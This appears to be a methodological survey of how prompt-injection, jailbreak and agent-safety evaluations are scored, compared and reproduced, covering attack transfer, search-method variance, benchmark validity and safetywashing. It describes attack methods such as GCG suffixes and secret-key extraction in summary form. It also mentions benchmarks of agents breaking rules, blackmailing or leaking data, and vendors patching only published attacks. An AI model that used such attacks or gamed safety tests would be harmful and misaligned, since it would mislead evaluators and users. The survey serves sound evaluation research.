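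The organisers call their rates an upper bound because participants saw the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. The lower-bound argument compares attackers with the same information, so the two claims are compatible. Against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. A better-prepared group with the same access might have succeeded in more of them, and an outsider who could not see the conversation might have succeeded in fewer. The 0.5% rate also depends on how many failed attempts participants happened to make, so it is not a strict bound in either direction.

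### Attacks transfer mostly in one direction

The organisers also built a fixed test from up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and replayed them on all 13 models and two others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, but in the replay attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, at 2.5%.

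Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5.

The organisers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that the 44 attacks come only from scenarios in which someone beat Opus 4.5, and those scenarios may be easy to attack on any model. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario.

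The result of a fixed test depends heavily on where its attacks came from. The 2,679 attacks include 344 that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, so most of them were too weak to beat the most robust models. The organisers have published 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL but did not transfer to any closed-source model. A benchmark made from those 95 would give all the closed-source models in the competition a perfect score, including the one with an attack success rate of 8.5%.

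### Repeating the whole search

An evaluator has to rerun the entire search to find out how much luck affects the result of an automated attack. Replaying the attack the search found only measures how reliably that attack works.

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a new search method, AdaLCPI, with several existing ones on agents that handle email, code repositories and workplace chat. Each model faced 81 combinations of task and attack goal. An AdaLCPI search could run the agent up to 129 times per combination, and it succeeded if any one of those runs did. On four of the seven models, the researchers repeated AdaLCPI and their main baseline with three random seeds, which set the random choices in a search. The table shows the average ASR and its standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points.

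| Model | Baseline search | AdaLCPI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 8.2 ± 1.9 | 68.3 ± 3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.3 ± 3.3 | 90.5 ± 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.8 ± 3.8 | 65.8 ± 0.7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.0 ± 5.8 | 73.7 ± 2.6 |

The standard deviations range from 0.7 to 5.8 points, and the pooled value for all eight is about 3.3. If two models were equally vulnerable and each faced one search per combination, their scores could easily differ by nine points. In the main experiment, the baseline search had an attack success rate of 37.0% against Gemma and 23.5% against Muse-Glimmer, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap shrinks to about three points when the results are averaged over three seeds.

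The search method makes a much larger difference. The next table compares AdaLCPI with TAP, an older method, and gives the highest ASR among the nine attack conditions in the study's main comparison.

| Model | TAP | AdaLCPI | Highest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.5% | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 1.2% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
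| Ministral-3-14B | 84.0% | 61.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.6% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3.7% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

Gemma appears far safer than Ministral under TAP but is more vulnerable by 30 points under AdaLCPI. An evaluator who used only TAP would miss this reversal however many seeds they ran, because changing the seed shows only the variation within one method.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of social engineering, shows the same limitation. It used a language model, GPT-5.4, to try to talk agents into sending money or giving away passwords. Part of the test was repeated three times, with three target models in two conditions. The standard deviation of the attack success rate across repeats ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points.

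The results fit groups of only about ten and six tasks, where a single task moves the score by 10 or 17 points, so the largest of these figures is less alarming than it looks. If the variation is independent between tasks, the standard deviation over the 160 Chinese tasks in the main results would be roughly two points. He and colleagues are probably right that their overall scores are stable between runs. But that stability applies to one attacker, and they acknowledge that a different attacking model could give different success rates.

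GPT-5.4 was also one of the models attacked. On the Chinese tasks, it and its successor GPT-6 had the lowest ASRs of the 11 models, at 18.1% and 16.9%, perhaps because GPT-5.4 attacks its own family less effectively. The English results support this explanation less, since three models from other developers had lower ASRs than GPT-5.4. Settling the question would require a second attacking model.

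The result also depends on the plan the attacker follows. The ASR against the small model Qwen3-8B was 84.3% with tasks that people wrote with advice from fraud specialists, but at most 31.3% with tasks written by language models. The human-written tasks took about an hour each to prepare, and a test that skipped this work would have made the same agent look much safer.

### One target, four attackers

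In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models each make 100 attempts to break into the same test server, which had three deliberately vulnerable services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25. An evaluator could therefore report an attack success rate of 25% or 85% for the same server setup, depending on the attacker. A single run would be even less informative, because results also varied between runs of the same attacker. The qwen model broke into nothing in 21 runs, one service in 18, two in 36 and all three in 25.

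A technical fault can distort such a comparison, as Claude's result shows. Anthropic's overloaded servers returned errors that cut 39 of Claude's runs short, and an early draft of the paper counted these errors as refusals by the model. By the paper's counts, Claude broke into all three services in all 58 runs that had no errors. On those runs alone, it would rank above Gemini instead of below it. This corrected figure may be slightly too favourable, because longer runs make more calls to the server and are therefore more likely to hit an error.

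The same fault in a safety test would make the agent look safer, because an attack that stops with a server error looks like one the agent resisted. Erdem recommends recording server errors separately from the model's own behaviour. Claude made all 100 runs within about seven hours, so a single outage could affect many of them. Spreading the runs over several days would have limited the number affected.

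The attackers' setups also differed. Claude ran at a higher temperature than the other three by mistake, and qwen kept the full history of its run while the others lost the older parts of theirs. The comparison is therefore between four attackers as configured, much like a comparison of agent systems.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target. That is enough to detect only large differences, such as 50% versus 19%. For medium-sized differences, Erdem suggests closer to 100 runs.

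### Three ways to match the attacks

Evaluators can compare systems in three ways, each with its own bias. They can use the same attacks on every system, search for attacks on each system with the same budget, or use the best attack anyone has found for each.

| Approach | What the score measures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | Resistance to known attacks | Too favourable to systems trained against similar attacks or more robust than the attacks' original targets |
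| Equal search budget | Resistance to one search method with limited effort | Too favourable to systems that this method suits badly or that take longer to break |
| Best attack found for each | The worst result so far | Too harsh on the system that attracted the most effort or skill |

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and allows paired comparisons, but it underestimates how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. A fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time on the original Llama and 5% on MetaSecAlign, while an adaptive search succeeded 100% of the time on the original and 96% on MetaSecAlign. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, either with no added defence or with any of seven defences. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time across these eight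 setups.

Even when every system is attacked with the same search budget, the size of that budget affects the gap between them. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario and broke 75% of scenarios with GPT-5 Mini and 100% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But half of the successes against GPT-5 Mini took 58 queries or more, so a budget of 58 would have given an attack success rate of about 38%. An attack can also suit one system better than another when the budgets are equal, as the results for Gemma and Ministral show.

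Using the best attack for each system comes closest to testing whether a determined attacker could succeed. But a company comparing its own product with a competitor's will usually know its own product better and attack it more effectively, which would make its own product look less safe. The best of many attacks may also owe part of its success to luck. In the Gray Swan competition, successful attacks often failed when the organisers replayed them on the same model. An evaluator who wants to know how often the best attack works should therefore run it again and count only the new runs.

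An evaluator can give every system the same attack budget, search with several methods, and then try each successful attack on the other systems. If an attack found on one system also works on another, the search on the second system missed a weakness. Sharing attacks this way partly corrects for unlucky searches, but it cannot find weaknesses that every search missed.

### Resampling attackers instead of attempts

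The uncertainty in an ASR should reflect what would happen if other people, or other searches, attacked the system. An evaluator can estimate this with a cluster bootstrap in which each attacker is one cluster:

1. From the list of participants, draw a new list of the same length at random, allowing repeats.
2. Include all of a participant's attempts each time that person is drawn.
3. Calculate the ASR of each system and the differences between systems.
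4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose ten people make 100 attempts each. Nine of them succeed once, and the tenth, an expert, succeeds 41 times. The attack success rate (ASR) is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If the evaluator treats the attempts as independent, the 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4%. Resampling the ten people with replacement gives an interval from 1% to 13%. About a third of the resampled groups don't include the expert, and their ASR is 1%. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because the result depends mostly on whether an expert happened to take part.

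When the same people attacked two systems, the evaluator should resample attackers and keep each person's attempts on both systems together. Differences in skill then partly cancel out, as differences in scenario difficulty do when both systems face the same scenarios. If the claim also covers scenarios beyond those tested, the evaluator has to resample scenarios too.

Resampling participants still assumes they are independent of one another, which they may not be. In the Gray Swan competition, one of the five groups of nearly identical attacks came from nine people. Treating participants who share an approach as one unit would be more cautious. Resampling also cannot represent kinds of attackers who never took part, such as a well-funded criminal group.

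For an automated attack, the unit of analysis is a complete search with its own seed. With three searches, a bootstrap is of little use because only ten different resamples are possible, but the evaluator can use the t-distribution instead. The baseline search against Muse-Glimmer had an average ASR of 30.0% and a standard deviation of 5.8 points over three seeds, which gives a 95% interval of about ±14 points. If the true spread is similar across models and methods, using the pooled standard deviation of 3.3 points narrows the interval to about ±4 points. Both intervals apply only to this search method and these 81 task-goal pairs.

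## Whether safety benchmarks rank systems alike

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok 4.20 ranked last among 11 models on a test of harmful requests and first on a test of prompt injection. Adding scenarios to either test would not resolve this conflict.

### Reliability and validity

A test is *reliable* if repeating it under similar conditions would rank the systems in nearly the same order. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves and correlated the models' scores on the two halves. R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm were all reliable by this measure, with correlations of at least 0.96 after the standard adjustment for the halves' shorter length.

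*Construct validity* is the extent to which scores reflect the concept evaluators want to measure. A reliable test can lack it. For example, an agent too weak to finish AgentHarm's harmful tasks looks safe every time it is tested.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks on whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to AI. *Convergent* evidence is a strong correlation between tests of the same concept. For example, InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test resistance to prompt injection, so they should rank models similarly. *Discriminant* evidence is a weaker correlation between tests of different concepts. If a prompt-injection test ranked models exactly as a general knowledge exam does, it would probably be measuring knowledge.

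Wang and colleagues follow Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, in treating validity as a property of a particular use of a score, not of the test itself. R-Judge tests how well a model judges other agents, so a high score is good evidence for a company choosing a model to monitor its agents but weak evidence for one choosing a model to handle email. Samuel Messick, another testing theorist, included the consequences of using a test in his account of validity. A benchmark that scores hacking agents only on the weaknesses they find could lead companies to deploy reckless ones.

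Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, start from the view that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. "Safety" may fail this condition because it may not be a single attribute that systems have in different amounts.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour, of which only two date from 2023, and ran 12 models on four of them:

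- AgentHarm, with 50 harmful tasks that an agent should refuse;
- AgentDojo, with 50 prompt-injection cases in each of five simulated workspaces;
- InjecAgent, with 50 prompt-injection cases;
- ODCV-Bench, with 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target by breaking ethical or legal rules, each in two versions.

They measured agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, rank the n models on each of the m benchmarks and add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks order the models alike, these totals spread out widely. If the orders are unrelated, high and low ranks tend to cancel. With S as the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average,

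W = 12S/[m²(n³ − n)]

Kendall's W is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 if every model has the same rank total. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of benchmarks, so the average for four benchmarks is 0.25.

Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94). The calculation covers the 11 models with complete results and excludes Llama 4 Maverick, which has no AgentHarm score because access to the model was limited. The rounded scores in the paper give a W of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties. All three values are below the average for random rankings.

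The study found no sign of agreement, but it was too small to rule agreement out. With 11 models and four benchmarks, Kendall's W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks. If the true average were 0.2, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three. InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to the comparison, because no attacks succeeded against ten of the 11 models and only one succeeded against Grok.

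Some differences between individual models are too large to be due to chance. Grok scored 74% for harm on AgentHarm, while no other model scored above 20%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4% and 6%, but injected instructions on AgentDojo succeeded against both every time.

That 100% is surprising for Opus 4.6, since indirect attacks on the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform succeeded against it only about 10% of the time. The attacks and scaffolds differed, so both results could be right. Li and colleagues defend their result by noting that four of the AgentDojo workspaces rank the models similarly, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. This agreement is evidence of reliability, but a mistake in the set-up or scoring could affect every workspace in the same way.

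### Comparing safety scores with outside measures

Wang and colleagues compared more models and found similarly weak agreement. Across 21 models, R-Judge and InjecAgent had a rank correlation of 0.30, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 when they left out one developer at a time. For InjecAgent and AgentHarm, the correlation was −0.33 across 19 models, with a range from −0.51 to −0.23. R-Judge and AgentHarm rankings were almost unrelated once the comparison included more than the first seven models.

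Random error in the scores cannot explain correlations this low. It weakens a correlation by a known factor:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If both reliabilities are 0.96, two tests of exactly the same thing would correlate at 0.96. These reliabilities account only for variation from the choice of items, not variation between runs, because each model ran just once.

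The audit also found that R-Judge's headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, and at 0.62 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.82 with MMLU and 0.55 to 0.78 with GPQA. But the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless, which comes from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA. The link with knowledge therefore depends on how the evaluator scores the answers.

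For the remaining comparisons, Wang and colleagues removed the part of each correlation that MMLU and GPQA scores could explain. The table gives the results for 19 to 21 models, with 95% intervals calculated by resampling developers. The R-Judge row uses the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless.

| Benchmark | Success at customer-service tasks | Resistance to jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
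|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) |

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, 0.72, has an interval that excludes zero. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that both measure it. But this result depends on which models could finish AgentHarm, and two had no usable score. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would be 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

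The correlations with task success are near zero, but their intervals are so wide that a substantial link remains possible in every row. They therefore do not establish discriminant validity, which would require showing that the safety tests measure more than competence.

### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark that mostly measures general ability lets a developer present a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named after this practice, combined 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. The score was the weighted sum of test results that varied most across the models. The paper then correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, where a higher result means a safer model.

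| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer not in the passage | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by Ren and colleagues, reports that around half of the benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. They warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and that intuition doesn't reliably predict which benchmarks will have one.

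A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. A more capable agent may be better at noticing that an email is forged, and would then score higher on a valid test. Such a test cannot show that the developer did anything for safety beyond building a more capable model. This limitation matters to someone judging the developer's safety research, but not to a buyer who only wants the safer agent.

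Later studies also found that the link varies from test to test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools when they have access to them, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40 models.

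Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with ability tests (sometimes negatively) than with one another. For example, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). All of these benchmarks use single questions, so the results may not apply to agents.

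### How well an average would order systems again

An evaluator may average several benchmarks, hoping that their differences cancel out. Evaluators can estimate how well this works using *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The invented example below scores three systems on three benchmarks by the percentage of attacks resisted.

| System | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average |
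|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

The variance components come from the same calculation as for models and scaffolds. The system component is 66.7, and the component for the interaction between systems and benchmarks, which includes random error, is 100. Averaging over n benchmarks divides the interaction by n, so the *generalizability coefficient* is

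G = system variance/(system variance + interaction variance/n)

For three benchmarks, G is 66.7/(66.7 + 33.3), or 0.67. It would be 0.40 with one benchmark and 0.89 with twelve. G is roughly the expected correlation between these averages and those from a new set of similar benchmarks. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks don't enter the formula because they shift all systems equally. They do matter for an absolute claim, such as that a system resists at least 75% of attacks, so evaluators use a *dependability coefficient* for these claims, which adds the benchmark variance to the error.

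In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras calculated the generalizability coefficient, G, for five models on four benchmarks, each run directly and through three scaffolds. The calculation treated both benchmarks and scaffolds as random, which adds more interaction terms to the denominator. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. If the true value is 0.251, repeating the study with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kinds would rank the models in a substantially different order, but the order would mostly hold if the true value is near the top of the interval.

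The interval is wide mainly because there are only five models. The estimate also varies with the data used: it is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 when a different method brings in a sixth model with incomplete results, and 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty answers. Gringras projects a G of only 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, and concludes that the data do not support using a single safety score for deployment decisions. The data also don't prove that every such score is unreliable. The four benchmarks test quite different behaviour, so a model has no obvious reason to do equally well on all of them.

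A much higher G can also mean little. In a 2026 Stanford student project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho gave four models 30 minutes each to find security weaknesses in a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. The safety score averaged two parts, one for keeping the service running and one for avoiding risks such as exposing customer data. With a model component of 0.0459 and an interaction component of 0.0136, G is 0.0459/(0.0459 + 0.0136/2), or 0.871.

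Ho gives no interval for this figure. The standard formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives 0 to 0.99. The paper also describes an alternative, multiplying the two parts, which would lower G to about 0.71.

Two of the models, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 235B, had the same safety score of 0.845 in both scenarios. Each found at most one of the 10 or 11 known weaknesses per scenario, and their scores were consistent mainly because they achieved so little that almost nothing could go wrong. Ho calls the study a pilot and warns against reading it as a ranking.

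### Different kinds of safety or poor measurement

Low agreement between benchmarks has two main explanations. The benchmarks may measure different kinds of safety, so a system can be strong in one and weak in another. Or they may measure poorly, because of random noise or because scores depend on the question format and scoring method. Campbell and Fiske proposed telling these explanations apart by measuring each of several concepts with each of several methods. The table shows the correlations to expect.

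| Comparison | Sound tests of different kinds of safety | Mostly noise | Mostly format or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same test, repeated | High | Low | High |
| Same concept, different method | High | Low | Low |
| Different concepts, same method | Low | Low | High |

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that there are different kinds of safety. It tests whether a few underlying abilities could explain 134 models' results on eight language-model benchmarks. One ability explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with a test of answering harmless requests, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness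 was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused requests.

The third ability is harder to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call it "contextual harm", but it is based on AdvBench, an ordinary set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a test about health. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for fixed phrases, so they may correlate because of that method rather than because they measure the same kind of safety.

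Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as a shared concept did. When the analysis divided scoring methods only into scoring by a language model and all other scoring, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. Results for gender and racial bias from one benchmark were also more alike than results for gender bias from two benchmarks.

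Labels such as "bias" are broad, so two research teams may use the same one to mean different things, and both may measure what they mean correctly. Desai and colleagues therefore don't take low correlations between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed.

A single benchmark can also mix several kinds of safety. Stewart and colleagues analysed 81 AI models' results on HarmBench. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests for copyrighted material predicted unseen results much better than any statistical model with a single ability. In contrast, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant ability behind refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. Whether refusal appears to be a single ability may depend on how varied the requests are.

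Benchmarks that are too easy or too hard also produce low agreement, because they leave few differences between systems to rank. Stewart and colleagues examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a collection of tests from Stanford. On three of the sets, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item. InjecAgent had the same problem in the study by Li and colleagues.

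For agents, most of the evidence needed to decide between the explanations is missing. An evaluator could test prompt injection and harmful requests in each of two simulated workplaces, and score every run both from the final state of the files and with a model judge. If the prompt injection results agreed across workplaces and scoring methods but differed from the harmful request results, that would be strong evidence for separate kinds of safety. Comparing scores with harm in actual use would be better still, but Li and colleagues found that nobody had checked these benchmarks against records of real incidents.

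Larger reviews suggest that validity problems extend well beyond these few benchmarks. Wang and colleagues cite a review of construct-validity problems across 445 language-model benchmarks (Bean and colleagues, 2025) and a review of 210 safety benchmarks (Yu and colleagues, 2026) that found recurring gaps between the behaviour a benchmark measures and the risk its authors write about. Of the 40 agent benchmarks catalogued by Li and colleagues, only two weight failures by how much harm they do, and 24 measure safety without measuring whether the agent does anything useful.

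## Whether published results can be reproduced

Other researchers can check a published safety comparison by rerunning the original code on the original data, testing the same agents again, or testing the conclusion on agents that the first study didn't use. Fields define "reproduce" and "replicate" differently, so the table gives each check its own name.

| Check | What stays the same | What is new | What a failure can reveal |
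|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Code and data | Nothing | Missing files or mistakes in the analysis |
| Repeating | Agents and test procedure | Runs, and perhaps scenarios | Luck, undocumented settings or a change in the product |
| Replicating | The claim | Agents, and usually scenarios and attackers | A conclusion that holds only for the first agents |

Only replication, which tests a finding on new agents, supports a claim about agents in general. Suppose a study of five agents finds that asking the user for confirmation halves the attack success rate (ASR). Re-running the code can show that the figures follow from the data, and repeating the test on the same five agents can show that the effect on them was not due to chance, but neither tests any other agents. A failed replication doesn't show that the first study was wrong about its own five agents.

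A repeat will rarely give exactly the same score. If attacks succeed in 20 of 100 scenarios and another team draws 100 new scenarios of the same kind, the two rates can easily differ by up to 11 percentage points by chance. Whether the second result is also statistically significant is a poor test of agreement. If the first study found a gap between two agents that was only just significant, and the true gap is exactly that size, an identical repeat will reach significance only half the time. A better test is to calculate the difference between the two studies' estimates, with its confidence interval.

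### Code that is missing or does not run

Much published research fails the easiest of these checks. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) spent more than eight person-years trying to re-run machine-learning research published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) gives their main figures. Of 744 papers, 298 came with an *artifact*, meaning code or other material needed to check the work. The team could run 46% of the artifacts, and 20% of the code they tested gave the published results. Even if that 20% refers to all 298 artifacts, the team reproduced the results of only about 60 papers, or 8% of the total. The other results may still be correct, but outsiders could not confirm them this way.

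More recent work is not clearly better. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 in which language models or agents check whether a suspected software weakness is real. Chen could access an artifact for 59 of them. In a sample of 18, ten completed their stated workflow as supplied, and one more did so after repairs to the software environment. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share that ran as supplied is wide, from 34% to 75%, and includes the older figure of 46%.

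Chen also checks whether code that runs confirms its claim. If a program reports that it has exploited a weakness, Chen runs it again on a version of the software with the weakness fixed. If the program still reports success, it was not detecting the weakness. Rerunning it only on the unfixed software would miss this error, just as rerunning ComtradeBench's original scorer would reward invented trade records again.

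Many conferences award badges to papers whose artifacts pass a review. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), the badges for working and reusable code certify that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. Researchers could submit working code and report figures from a different, more favourable run. The review is also optional, and most venues conduct it after accepting the paper.

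### Papers that do not identify the model

To repeat a test, an evaluator has to know exactly what the first team tested. An older review of machine learning in security, by Arp and colleagues (2022), found more basic problems. They checked 30 papers from leading conferences between 2011 and 2021 for ten common pitfalls. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* reports that 90% of the papers had sampling bias and 60% relied on an unsuitable threat model.

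*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) updated this work for language models. Fifteen researchers reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. They looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers' authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

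The most common problem was that readers could not tell which version of a model the researchers had used. This affected 53 papers fully and another nine in part, and none mentioned it. In 34 papers, the reviewers found that researchers had extended, or probably extended, their conclusions to models they had not tested. These papers would need a replication on other models to support their claims.

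Evertz and colleagues then measured how much the model version matters. They told each model to keep a key secret, then made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore have reported either figure. Success rates differed by only 1.5 percentage points between versions of GPT-4 and 0.5 between versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and these differences could be due to chance.

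Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but many copies are compressed to save memory. Evertz and colleagues tested copies of CodeLlama 7B from two sources. Without compression, the attack success rate was 18.2% for the first copy and 19.4% for the second. After compression to 8 bits per number, it was 14.3% for the first and 63.3% for the second. To repeat such a test, an evaluator needs the exact file, not just the model's name and size.

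### Products that change after the test

Even an exact version number may not be enough to reproduce a result from a deployed agent, because the vendor can change the model, the scaffold, the system prompt and any filters around them without telling users. Vendors also retire old versions, after which outsiders can no longer test them. Few researchers even report when they ran their tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), which found that only 18.4% of 4,766 papers evaluating language models gave an explicit evaluation date.

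Vendors have a particular reason to change a product after a safety test, because they can learn from the published results which attacks to block. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of jailbreaks and test results, provides an early example. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. Strings developed on the open model Vicuna succeeded on 47% of 100 requests to GPT-3.5. When Chao and colleagues repeated the test on 5 June 2024, after the benchmark's release, the rate was about 5%. They think safety patches are the likely reason for the drop.

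Failing to reproduce the original 47% that summer would not have shown that the figure was wrong or that GPT-3.5 had become safe. In the original tests, another attack had succeeded on 93% of requests to the same model, and a patch against one attack may not stop others. To check whether the vendor has fixed the underlying weakness, an evaluator can replay the published attacks and also search for new ones. If only the published attacks have stopped working, the vendor has probably blocked just those.

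Updates can also make a model less safe. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models against two families of jailbreaks. The attempts succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, a minor update to Fable 5. For attacks that made a single attempt at persuasion, the success rate rose from 0.42% for Fable 5 to 7.63% for Fable 5.1. A company that approved a product because of Fable 5's score would need to test it again if the vendor switched to Fable 5.1.

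Changes over time can also distort a comparison between products. If an evaluator tests one agent in January and another in June, the second vendor has had five more months to block published attacks. Testing both in the same week removes most of this problem. Evaluators can also include an open-weight model, stored as a fixed file and run in a fixed scaffold, in every round. If that model's score shifts by more than chance would explain, the test has changed, but if only the product's score shifts, the product has probably changed.

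Saved outputs remain useful after a product has changed. Chao and colleagues store each attack prompt with the model's response and the verdict, so others can rescore the responses later. They also chose an open-weight model, Llama 3 70B, as their judge. It agreed with human experts 90.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 (90.3%), which OpenAI could change.

Publishing every attack helps attackers as well as researchers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a policy of treating each release as irreversible and considering the worst realistic harm before publishing. It also says that developers may increasingly set their systems to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks. A system could then do well on published attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

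Evaluators who withhold their attacks can still make other parts of their work public. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats open data, open code and preregistration as separate commitments. For example, a company that cannot publish records from its live systems may be able to publish its code and register its analysis in advance.

### One model, three institutes

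Evaluators can fail to reproduce each other's results even when they test the same model. In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore carried out the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Each ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on the same model. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but they got different scores.

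Gringras recounts in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) that the institutes compared their methods and traced the differences to how the scoring program found the answer in the model's text and to the limit on the text's length. If the limit cuts off a correct solution before the final number, the program counts it as wrong. The network concluded that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes."

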